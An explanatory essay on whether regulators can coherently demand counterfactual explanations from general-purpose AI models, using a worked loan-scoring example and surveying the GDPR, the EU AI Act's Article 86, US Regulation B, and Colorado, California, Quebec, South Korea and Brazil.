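# Can regulators coherently demand counterfactual explanations from general-purpose AI models?

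## What a counterfactual explanation is, and what a general-purpose model is

A counterfactual explanation is a statement that a decision would have been different if certain inputs had been different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) brought the idea into the legal debate about automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year but would have lent to them at £45,000. Lenders and employers use computer models to make or prepare many such decisions. Some of those models are now large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and were not built specifically for lending or hiring. Whether a regulator can sensibly demand counterfactual explanations of their decisions depends on details that are easiest to see in a case small enough to work out by hand.

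Suppose a bank scores each applicant with a single rule. It takes twice the yearly income in units of €10,000, subtracts three points for every missed payment, and adds one point for every year in the current job. Approval needs 6 points. An applicant with €30,000, one missed payment and one year in the job gets 6 − 3 + 1 = 4, and the bank refuses. Here are three changes that would have led to a loan:

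| Change, with everything else as it was | New score |
|---|---|
| Income of €40,000 | 8 − 3 + 1 = 6 |
| No missed payment | 6 − 0 + 1 = 7 |
| Three years in the job | 6 − 3 + 3 = 6 |

All three are true explanations of the same refusal, and there are more. An income of €35,000 together with two years in the job also comes to 6.

The bank's rule is its decision function, the thing that turns a given input into a decision. Call it f, and call the applicant's data x. The decision boundary is the line between the inputs that get a loan and the inputs that do not, and this applicant stands two points short of it. Wachter and colleagues take as the ideal explanation the one that alters the facts least, the "closest possible world" in the language of philosophers. In symbols:

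x* = the x′ with the smallest d(x, x′), among all x′ for which f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Of all the inputs that would have received a different decision, we choose the one with the smallest distance d from the real input. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the chosen input x′ must produce the wanted outcome y′. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) write this requirement as f(x′) = y′ in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*.

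Euros and years have no common unit, so someone has to choose d. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the typical spread of that input among the people in the data (the median distance from the median) and adding up the results. If the spread is €10,000 for income, one for missed payments and four years for time in the job, then the raise and the clean record are each at distance 1, the two extra years are at 0.5, and the nearest counterfactual is three years in the job. At a bank where the spread is €25,000 for income and two years for time in the job, the raise is nearest, at 0.4.

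The choice of d can change the explanation substantially. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades and asked what changes would have given one weak student an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the answer included an earlier grade average of 8.4, on a scale that ends near 4. With the rescaled distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the entrance-test score rose from 18.3 to 34.9. Choosing d is also partly a value judgement about what counts as a small change in somebody's life.

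### What makes a counterfactual good

An explanation is valid if making the stated change and rerunning the system flips the decision. If the bank had told the applicant that €38,000 would be enough, the explanation would have been invalid, because the score at that income is 5.6 and the bank would refuse the loan again. An explanation is minimal if no smaller change would have flipped the decision. "You would have got the loan at €60,000" is valid but not minimal, since it describes a raise three times as large as necessary. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, use a related test that doesn't require a measure of distance. They look for a set of inputs that flips the decision when all of them are changed, but not when only some are. "€40,000 and no missed payment" fails that test because either change alone is enough.

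A valid and minimal explanation can still be useless as advice. The missed payment lies in the past. Hearing about it helps an applicant who never missed it and wants to correct the record, but an applicant who did miss it can do nothing with the information. Actionability is the further requirement that the person can make the change. In the law-school example, the counterfactuals for Black students combined a higher test score with being white. No student can act on that, though a lawyer might be glad to have it. (The reverse inference fails, as Wachter and colleagues point out: an explanation that leaves race out does not show that race played no part.)

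Recourse is a change that the affected person can make to get a better decision. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, propose sending refused applicants a "flipset", a list of such changes. In their made-up example, the applicant can go from five credit cards to three, cut debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings and a retirement account. Some people have no recourse, or none they could realistically use. Under the bank's rule, an applicant with the same income and job but four missed payments would score −5 and would need an income of €85,000. For simple additive rules like this one, Ustun and colleagues can compute whether a person has any feasible way to get a better decision, and can prove it when there is none.

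A true counterfactual can still be bad advice, and even a careful bank could miss the difference. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, separate the question of what profile would have got the loan from the question of what actions would have led to that profile. If our applicant reaches €40,000 by moving to a new employer, time in the job drops to zero, the score is 8 − 3 + 0 = 5, and the bank refuses again. The explanation was still true, because it described what would happen if everything else stayed the same. It also assumed, as Verma and colleagues note of all such advice, that the bank would still be using the same rule.

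### Weighted factors and inner workings

Another common way for a bank to explain a refusal is to list weighted factors. The best-known method for producing such a list, SHAP, takes the difference between the applicant's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs. Suppose the average applicant has an income of €40,000, half a missed payment and four years in the job, for a score of 10.5. Our applicant scores 6.5 points lower, of which SHAP attributes 3 to the short time in the job, 2 to income and 1.5 to the missed payment. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show the applicant that two more points would have been enough, or that the loan would have been approved without the missed payment, which has the smallest weight. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make the general objection that the weights explain a score, while the applicant wants to know about a decision, which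 may also depend on other things. For example, a lender might accept a risky customer at a high enough interest rate.

Another way to explain a decision is to describe how the model works inside. For the bank's rule, this takes one sentence, from which anyone can derive every counterfactual. But even the law-school network, which is very small, has 941 internal weights. A counterfactual describes only how the output depends on the input, so people can look for one by trying different inputs. This is its great attraction, and Wachter and colleagues base their legal argument on it. However, each counterfactual shows one point on the far side of the boundary and very little about where the rest of the boundary runs.

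### What changes when a language model decides

The bank's rule is a narrow system, built for one kind of decision with a fixed list of inputs. Developers train a general-purpose model for many tasks. Large language models are the main example, and people call the most capable of them at any given time frontier models. The same model can translate a letter, write software and sort job applications. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that many organisations use such models to screen CVs without adapting them to the task.

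The input is then free text, with no fixed list of things that could have been different. Two application letters can differ in tone, order and spelling as well as in their facts. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) tested automated decisions on consumer complaints and found that two versions of the same complaint, differing in style, got different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 per cent of the time. The differences persisted among rewrites that had passed a separate check for factual accuracy. So "had you phrased it differently" can be a true counterfactual, and possibly the nearest one. Distance is also harder to define. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) measures it both by how much of the wording changed and by similarity of meaning, and does not claim to have found the smallest change among all possible texts.

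A language model's answer also depends on chance. The model produces its answer piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most probable pieces, and at zero the software should always pick the most probable one. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why answers can vary even then. Servers process many users' requests together, the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers, and because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different sum. The company also describes how to remove this source of variation, so a bank running its own servers could have a repeatable decision function.

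Commercial models can vary considerably between runs. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) put 572 CVs through several models seven times. With identical inputs and instructions, the shortlist changed by up to 18 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 30 per cent for GPT-6 Luna, partly because coarse scores left many candidates tied at the cut-off. An employer using such a model would therefore reject some applicants whom another run would have shortlisted. The reasoning models in the study accept only the default temperature, so an employer cannot lower it to reduce the randomness. For such a system, f(x) is a probability, such as approval in 30 runs out of 100, and "a different decision" has to be defined, for instance as approval in most runs.

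This blurs the boundary but doesn't necessarily remove it. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B predict from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000. Its answers were stable across fifty wordings of the question, except in a narrow band around the boundary. But the task had two listed inputs, and a CV doesn't come with a list of inputs.

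The deployer, the party that uses the system to make decisions, also writes part of the decision function. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave fourteen models a standing instruction to act as a hiring manager and to answer only "yes" or "no". Changing the instruction or the form of answer changes the decision function, even when the model stays the same. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tried six forms of answer with four models on 210 CVs. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail verdicts did, and when a model compared two candidates, the order in which it received them affected its choice. They conclude that tests should cover the whole configured system. Explanations should too, because a counterfactual is true of a model together with its instructions and its form of answer. In a ranking, it also depends on who else applied.

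Finally, the model usually comes from another company, the provider, which can replace it. The deployer may only be able to send text and receive text. In that case it can't use methods that search for counterfactuals using the model's internal weights, and has to rely on trial and error. A deployer such as a busy personnel department also probably won't know which version of the model it used unless it deliberately records this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) addressed its requests to the "latest" version of a decision model called Jev, and its main runs did not log which version answered.

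### Three ways to use a language model in a decision

How much these difficulties matter depends on what the language model is used for. In the simplest case, it makes the decision itself. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) uses a single prompt to request both a loan decision and a friendly note to the applicant, with "specific, doable steps" if the loan is refused. All the difficulties above apply, and nothing in the prompt tests whether the recommended steps would change the decision.

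In other cases, the model produces a score that another rule then uses. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), the model receives the listed features of a loan and returns a probability of full repayment, to which a lender could apply any cut-off. Explanations are then exact about the rule but uncertain about the score. Suppose our bank replaced years in the job with a grade for job stability, which a language model assigns after processing the employer's letter, and our applicant got a 1. "You would have got the loan at €40,000" is still exactly true if the grade stays the same, and anyone can check it by hand. What the letter would have had to contain for a grade of 3 depends on the language model, so the answer is uncertain.

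The model may also only put another system's decision into words. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) used a conventional statistical model to refuse the loans, computed the SHAP weights, and had language models turn them into letters. One letter explained that the applicant's repayment period of 48 months was far above the average of around 18 among approved applicants. The letter reads well, but it only restates a weighted factor in prose, and the applicant does not learn which period the lender would have accepted. The language model can also misstate the factors. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) document a single case in which a very small model reversed the direction of three of the four factors it had received. Stronger models can be expected to do better. Because the system that made the decision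 is narrow, the lender can also catch such an error by comparing the letter with that system's output.

### The question and three answers

A demand for counterfactual explanations from general-purpose models is coherent if something definite would count as meeting it and somebody could tell whether a given answer does. One view is that regulators can demand them from any model, since a counterfactual concerns only inputs and outputs, and a deployer can look for one by changing the input and running the system again. A second view is that the demand has no single right answer, because many counterfactuals are true of the same decision and which one is "nearest" depends on how somebody chooses to measure distance. A third view is that regulators should demand them only from systems built to give them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Pratama and Tseng cite, makes a similar argument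 that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable by construction.

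## What laws now require about explaining automated decisions

None of the main laws on automated decisions explicitly requires a counterfactual explanation. Most require reasons, factors or "logic", and let the company choose the form of its explanation. The closest thing to an official endorsement of counterfactual explanations is one paragraph of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment about a phone contract, and that paragraph is easy to overinterpret.

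### The right to an explanation in the GDPR

A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had rated her as not creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about how the assessment worked. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. The dispute continued because the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, thought the company had already told her enough. The company had sent her a score that indicated very good credit, despite having rated her as not creditworthy, and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting" in the score.

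CK's claim rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears in neither article. It appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, which has no binding force of its own, and lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

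The Vienna court that heard the enforcement case appointed an expert, who said the company should give CK the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The company should also give her a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. An applicant to the bank in our example, which uses a three-term rule, could work out every possible counterfactual from much less information.

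The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result, mainly because nobody can effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation has to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", and be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and the complexity of the operations does not excuse the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) from explaining them. So a bank that uses a large language model can't refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that nobody really knows how the model produced it.

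Under paragraph 62 of the judgment, the Austrian court "could" find a counterfactual explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible for profiling like that in CK's case. Such an explanation would tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The passage permits counterfactuals but does not require them. It leaves the assessment to a national court, and the words "inter alia" leave room for other kinds of explanation. The binding ruling at the end of the judgment does not repeat the suggestion. A company could also comply by describing its criteria clearly, without using counterfactuals.

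A counterfactual alone might also fail to meet the Court's requirement that people be able to understand which of their data went into the decision. If our bank wrote only "you would have got the loan at €40,000", the applicant would learn that income counted, but not that the bank had also used the missed payment and the time in the job. A safer letter would name all three inputs and then give one or two changes that would have led to approval. The bank could choose which changes to give, because the Court did not ask for the nearest one or explain how to measure nearness.

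It is uncertain how far the suggestion extends beyond credit scoring. The GDPR defines profiling broadly enough to include, for example, any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's performance at work, so an employer who has a language model assess CVs is profiling the candidates. But the Court referred specifically to profiling "such as that at issue", and a credit score usually has a fixed list of inputs to vary. The judgment leaves open what one would vary in an application letter.

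CK also worried that the company could give her false information. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave her part of what she wanted. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference between the good score it had sent her and the assessment that lost her the contract. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A regulator may therefore see much more than the applicant, possibly enough to test a counterfactual by running the system again, but the judgment does not give the applicant a right to such a test.

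All this depends on the decision being fully automated, though the Court has interpreted that condition broadly. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023, it held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a language model that only produces a score. But if a recruiter really weighs the model's assessment against other evidence, Article 22 probably doesn't apply. Article 15 guarantees information about the logic "at least" for Article 22 decisions, so the candidate would have a much weaker claim to that information.

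### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objects that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposed text instead lists the conditions under which a company may make fully automated decisions.

Member states seem to have resisted this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. On 21 October, the member states agreed on their negotiating position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes several changes to the GDPR in that position, none of which concerns Article 22. Article 22 keeps its old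 wording for now, because negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament also has a position. Parliament had none four days after the agreement, when Rijo (2026) reported on it in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*.

A less noticed part of the Commission's package, which may matter more to people who want explanations, would let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A lender might try to use this against a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would give the applicant only limited help, because the Court tied the right to contesting a decision, not to preparing a better application. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (February 2026) is narrower and would require the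 company to demonstrate an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal in order to demand compensation.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which also covers decisions that people make with the help of an AI system. Under the current wording, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right belongs to people affected by a decision that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

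Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI. According to the summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they include uses in schools, workplaces, policing, migration and the courts, and in deciding who gets essential services. Credit checks on individuals are among the essential services. Article 86 excludes only the systems under point 2 of the list, critical infrastructure. A system built on a general-purpose model can be high-risk when its intended use is screening CVs, but the model itself is not on the list merely because it could screen them. The deployer owes the explanation, even where the Act gives the provider other duties.

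A recruiter who considers a model's ranking before making their own decision could therefore owe an explanation under Article 86 even where Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. For fully automated decisions the GDPR comes first, since Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Article 86 does not mention counterfactuals. "You would have got an interview with two more years of experience" may convey a main element of the decision, but it can't be enough by itself because it leaves out the AI system's role.

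It is hard to tell whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law published that July, kept this date but postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main high-risk rules. Those sections now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. Before the amendment, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave the same date.

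Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A deployer can argue that no Annex III system will legally be high-risk until December 2027, so the right to an explanation does not yet apply to any system. An applicant can reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators postponed specific sections but left this article alone. The reasons for the delay also support the applicant. The European Union said that technical standards and guidance were late and that national authorities were not yet in place, but an employer does not need a technical standard to tell a candidate what part a model played in a rejection.

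However, the deployer has a stronger argument in Article 111(2), the rule on older systems. If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use when the postponed rules start to apply in December 2027, the Act will apply to its operators, including deployers, "only if" its design changes significantly after that. Every system in use today predates the deadline. Read literally, the rule means that a private employer owes no explanation under Article 86 now, and may owe none later if the system stays the same. Deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

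A court might read the rule more narrowly. The recital about it mainly deals with letting companies keep selling an existing type of system without new requirements or certification, which has little to do with a rejected candidate's right to an explanation. It is also unclear whether an employer who replaces the language model inside a recruitment system has significantly changed the system's design. No court or authority seems to have settled either point. So a candidate rejected by a fully automated system in December 2026 has a solid claim under the GDPR, but if a recruiter made the final decision, the candidate has little more than an arguable claim under Article 86.

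### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which dates from the 1970s, and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to explain why they refuse credit. A creditor normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The duty is the same whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a language model made the decision. The creditor must give specific reasons, including the principal ones, and can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

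Under the regulation's official interpretation, a creditor does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice may give "length of residence" as a reason, for example, without adding that the period was too short. A creditor therefore has no duty to tell applicants how to improve, or even in which direction a factor would have to change. Consumer groups have asked for more than this. The reasons must be accurate and relate to factors that the creditor actually considered or scored. The creditor may not leave out any principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the interpretation advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

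For scoring systems, the official interpretation describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons. The creditor can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or it can compare the applicant with those who only just passed. Suppose that at the bank in our example, the applicants who just passed averaged €35,000 in income, half a missed payment and one year in the job, for a score of 6.5.

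| Factor | Our applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Missed payments | −3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Time in the job | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The main reason for the refusal is the short time in the job if the applicant is compared with everyone who applied, but the missed payment if the comparison is with those who just passed. In the second comparison, time in the job is not a reason at all, even though two more years in the job would have been enough to get the loan. The bank could send either list of reasons, and the official interpretation also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results to one of these. For decades, then, American credit law has allowed more than one right answer to why a lender refused, without treating the duty to give reasons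 as meaningless.

A lender could include a counterfactual in such a notice, but relying on it alone would be risky. "We would have approved you with three years in the job" identifies one factor but omits the missed payment, which may well be a principal reason. When a language model has assessed free text, such as a letter from the applicant's employer, the lender must know what in the text counted against the applicant before it can give an accurate reason.

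The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in Circular 2022-03 that creditors could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau also warned that methods that explain a model after the fact only approximate it, and that creditors had to be able to check that the approximation was accurate. Circular 2023-03 addressed the checklist of reasons on the Bureau's sample form. If an algorithm turned somebody down because of their profession, for instance, a lender that ticked "insufficient income" would probably break the rules.

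The Bureau withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the statute and the regulation, which the circulars only interpreted.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau may also have issued a new circular. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that Circular 2026-03, dated 5 May 2026, holds lenders fully responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons, even if their model is proprietary or "uninterpretable". If so, the Bureau returned within a year to a position it had withdrawn. But a trade-magazine column is thin evidence for an official act, and Liput heads a company that sells risk-management services. The reported number, month and content are also suspiciously close to those of the 2022 circular. A careful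 lender would rely on Regulation B, which leads to much the same result.

### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care in which a high-risk AI system was a substantial factor. After an adverse decision, the deployer would have had to disclose the principal reasons, how and how much the system contributed, what type of data it processed, and where the data came from. People could also have corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review where technically feasible. The law did not require deployers to say what would have changed the decision, although the right to correct data would have made that information useful.

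The state postponed this act and then repealed it. Its replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law appears to centre on a plain-language description of the decision and the automated technology's role in it. That would bring it closer to Article 86 of the AI Act than to Regulation B. The implementing rules are still in draft, so the exact content of a Colorado notice is not yet settled.

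California's privacy agency has given businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans or health care, until 1 January 2027 to comply with its rules. The rules apply if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. On request, the business has to explain in plain language why it used the technology, what the outcome was, and what logic the technology followed. The explanation of the logic must let the person understand how the technology processed their data to produce its output. It "may" include the parameters behind that output, and the business can withhold trade secrets. As in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the standard is what a person can understand. A counterfactual could help to meet it, though the rules don't mention one. Much of the data that banks hold is covered by federal financial privacy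 law instead of California's privacy act, so the rules probably matter more to employers and landlords than to banks.

### Different wording in Quebec, South Korea and Brazil

Quebec's private-sector privacy law is more explicit than the GDPR about explaining individual decisions. When a business makes a decision exclusively by automated means, the person affected can ask for the reasons and for "the principal factors and parameters" that led to it. A general account of how the system works would not answer that request. A counterfactual might illustrate the answer, but the person would still be entitled to the factors.

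South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that supply high-impact AI to prepare a plan for explaining its results, the main criteria behind them and the data used for training, but only as far as this is technically feasible. A company with an opaque model could therefore argue that an explanation was impossible, an argument that the EU's highest court has ruled out. In Brazil, a company has to give clear information about the criteria and procedures behind an automated decision, but it may withhold trade secrets. If it does, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination instead.

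| Law | Who owes it | Trigger | Required content | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Controller | Request about a fully automated decision with significant effects | Procedure and principles actually applied, including which personal data the system used | Not required; a national court may find it sufficient for profiling |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 (current effect disputed) | Deployer | Request about a significant, adverse decision based on the output of an Annex III system | Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision | Unmentioned; not sufficient alone |
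| US Regulation B | Creditor | Refusal of credit or other adverse action, automated or not | Specific principal reasons | Unmentioned; not sufficient if it omits a principal reason |
| Colorado's 2024 act (repealed) | Deployer | Adverse consequential decision in which AI was a substantial factor | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, type and source of data | Unmentioned |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Deployer | Adverse consequential decision involving automated technology | Apparently a description of the decision and of the technology's role; rules in draft | Open until the rules are final |
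| California's automated-decision rules (compliance by January 2027) | Business using the technology | Request about a significant decision with little or no human involvement | Purpose, logic and outcome | Unmentioned; could help to explain the logic |
| Quebec's private-sector privacy law | Business making the decision | Request about an exclusively automated decision | Reasons, principal factors and parameters, personal data used | Unmentioned; not sufficient alone |
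| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Company supplying high-impact AI | Supply of a high-impact system | Plan for explaining results, main criteria and training data, where technically feasible | Unmentioned |
| Brazil's data protection law | Controller | Request about a fully automated decision | Criteria and procedures, subject to trade secrets | Unmentioned |

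## The case for demanding counterfactuals from any model

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues believed that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, and that such a right would face two practical problems. Nobody knew how to explain the inner workings of a complex model to a layperson, and companies did not want to reveal their trade secrets. They suggested that companies instead give counterfactual explanations to everyone who asked, even if the person had got what they wanted or a human had taken part in the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since found a right to an explanation in the GDPR, but a company that uses a large language model still faces both practical problems.

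Wachter and colleagues doubted that a layperson could get a meaningful account of the inside of a large network. People can hold about seven items in working memory, and the networks of the time had more than ten million adjustable numbers. A law requiring such an account could in effect ban many standard methods. A counterfactual avoids the problem because it only describes what the output depends on. It can be correct even if that dependence makes no sense. If somebody trusts a person for being a Capricorn, "I would trust you less if you weren't a Capricorn" correctly explains that trust, although star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness. A bank could truthfully explain a foolish decision in the same way, and the applicant would at least learn that it was foolish.

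Another way to avoid the inner workings is to replace the complex model with a simple approximation that is roughly accurate near the applicant's case. Wachter and colleagues show that this can fail badly even with a single input. They looked for an input that would bring the score from a curved function down to −10. One straight-line approximation put it at −2.5, where the real score was 91.5. Another put it at about 0.9, which was a local peak. The counterfactual, computed from the real function, gave the correct answer of 2.15.

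### Understanding, contesting and changing a decision

A counterfactual is meant to serve three aims, and the first is to help people understand why they got a decision. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to estimate diabetes risk from eight inputs, and asked what input values would have given each patient a risk score of about 0.5. For one woman, the answer was an insulin level of 154.3 two hours after a glucose test. Doctors already say something similar when they warn that a body mass index above 40 means greater risk, but the counterfactual is more personal because it takes the patient's other data into account.

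The second aim is to help people contest a decision. The GDPR lets them correct wrong data, but as Wachter and colleagues read it, companies do not have to say which records influenced the decision, so a person might have to check tens of thousands of records. A counterfactual about the missed payment would tell our applicant which one to check first.

An explanation of the model's decision is useful if the model runs again with corrected data, or if an employee reconsidering the case takes the model's assessment into account. If the employee ignores the model and decides the case from scratch, the explanation makes no practical difference.

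The third aim is recourse, a way to get a better decision next time. *The Perils of Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) describes how recourse came to be seen as an ethical gold standard for AI explanations.

Such advice assumes that the lender will still be using the same model. Wachter and colleagues suggested that a company could either "freeze" the model for that person or promise by contract to grant the loan if the person meets the stated terms within a certain period. The contract seems the better one to put into law, because it turns a prediction into an obligation. A bank that had promised our applicant a loan at €40,000 within a year would owe it even if the bank had since replaced its model.

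The law gives more support to the first two aims than to the third. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an explanation must enable people to "understand and challenge" the decision. Wachter and colleagues conceded that helping people get a better result later does not appear to be an aim of the GDPR.

### Checking the answer by running the model again

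The best argument for including general-purpose models is that "we would have approved you at €40,000" is a claim about how the system behaves. To check it, someone changes the income in the file and runs the same system again. The procedure is the same for a three-term rule and a model with billions of weights, and the person checking doesn't need to know how either works. So size and opacity don't matter in principle. Wachter and colleagues proposed that companies offer "auditing APIs", interfaces through which individuals or trusted auditors could request counterfactuals or compute their own. The company would have to keep a copy of the model that made the decision, or else compute the counterfactuals when it makes the decision.

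Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) adapt the method to language models in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*. They replace words or whole sentences of the prompt with underscores, run the model again, and use a second program to check whether the output still has a characteristic such as toxicity. Their case studies cover the tone and political leaning of texts, not decisions about people. But they connect the method to Article 86 of the AI Act, since explaining an AI system's role presumably includes explaining why it produced a particular output about a particular person.

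Because a language model's answers can vary between runs, Goethals and colleagues frame the question in terms of probabilities. Suppose a model approves our applicant in 30 runs out of 100, and in 80 out of 100 when the file shows three years in the job instead of one. With 100 runs, the margin of error is at most about nine percentage points, far less than the difference between the two results, so the bank can truthfully write that two more years would probably have led to approval. Smaller effects take more runs to establish. To measure the 30 per cent to within three points, the bank would need about 900 runs, which may be a nuisance but doesn't make the demand incoherent.

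*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes letting affected people do the testing, because a company that chooses the counterfactual can choose a convenient one. In a hypothetical example, an AI hiring tool gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 in a test interface, and her score rises to 0.71. The employer then has to justify the difference. Applicants could run up to 50 queries on the version of the tool that assessed them, but would not see its weights or training data. Failing to keep that version would count against the employer.

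A company could cheat by connecting the test interface to a better-behaved model than the one it really uses. Stewart compares this to emissions-testing fraud and proposes unannounced audits. With that safeguard, the proposal may be the strongest version of the argument, since nobody has to trust the company's account of its own system.

However, rerunning the model is much better for checking an answer than for finding one. For the bank's rule, one run is enough to confirm that €40,000 would have worked. Confirming that no smaller change would have worked requires a search, and an application letter can be changed in endless ways. A regulator who relies on this argument should therefore ask for a valid counterfactual and be careful about asking for the nearest one.

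### Responsibility for choosing a complex system

A bank that uses a language model could have used a three-term rule. It presumably chose the model because it expected to benefit, and the applicant had no say. If complexity excused the bank from explaining its decisions, companies with the most opaque systems would have the lightest duties, and so a reason to prefer them. So anyone who chooses a complex system to make decisions about people must be able to explain those decisions, or not use the system. The Court of Justice and, for a time, the American credit regulator rejected complexity as an excuse.

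In *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, Loredan (2026) bases a similar argument on Article 25 of the GDPR, which obliges companies to build data protection into their systems. The duty applies both when a company chooses how to process data and when it does the processing. A company that claims an explanation is technically impossible after refusing somebody has therefore raised the problem too late, because it should have considered explanations before choosing the system.

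MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation* recalls an objection by the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale that the user of an AI system, such as an immigration officer, may have to explain a result they do not fully understand, much of which may depend on the provider's data and setup. This is a good objection to asking the officer how the model works inside, but a weaker one to asking for counterfactuals, because the officer's agency could change the file and run the system again if the provider allowed it.

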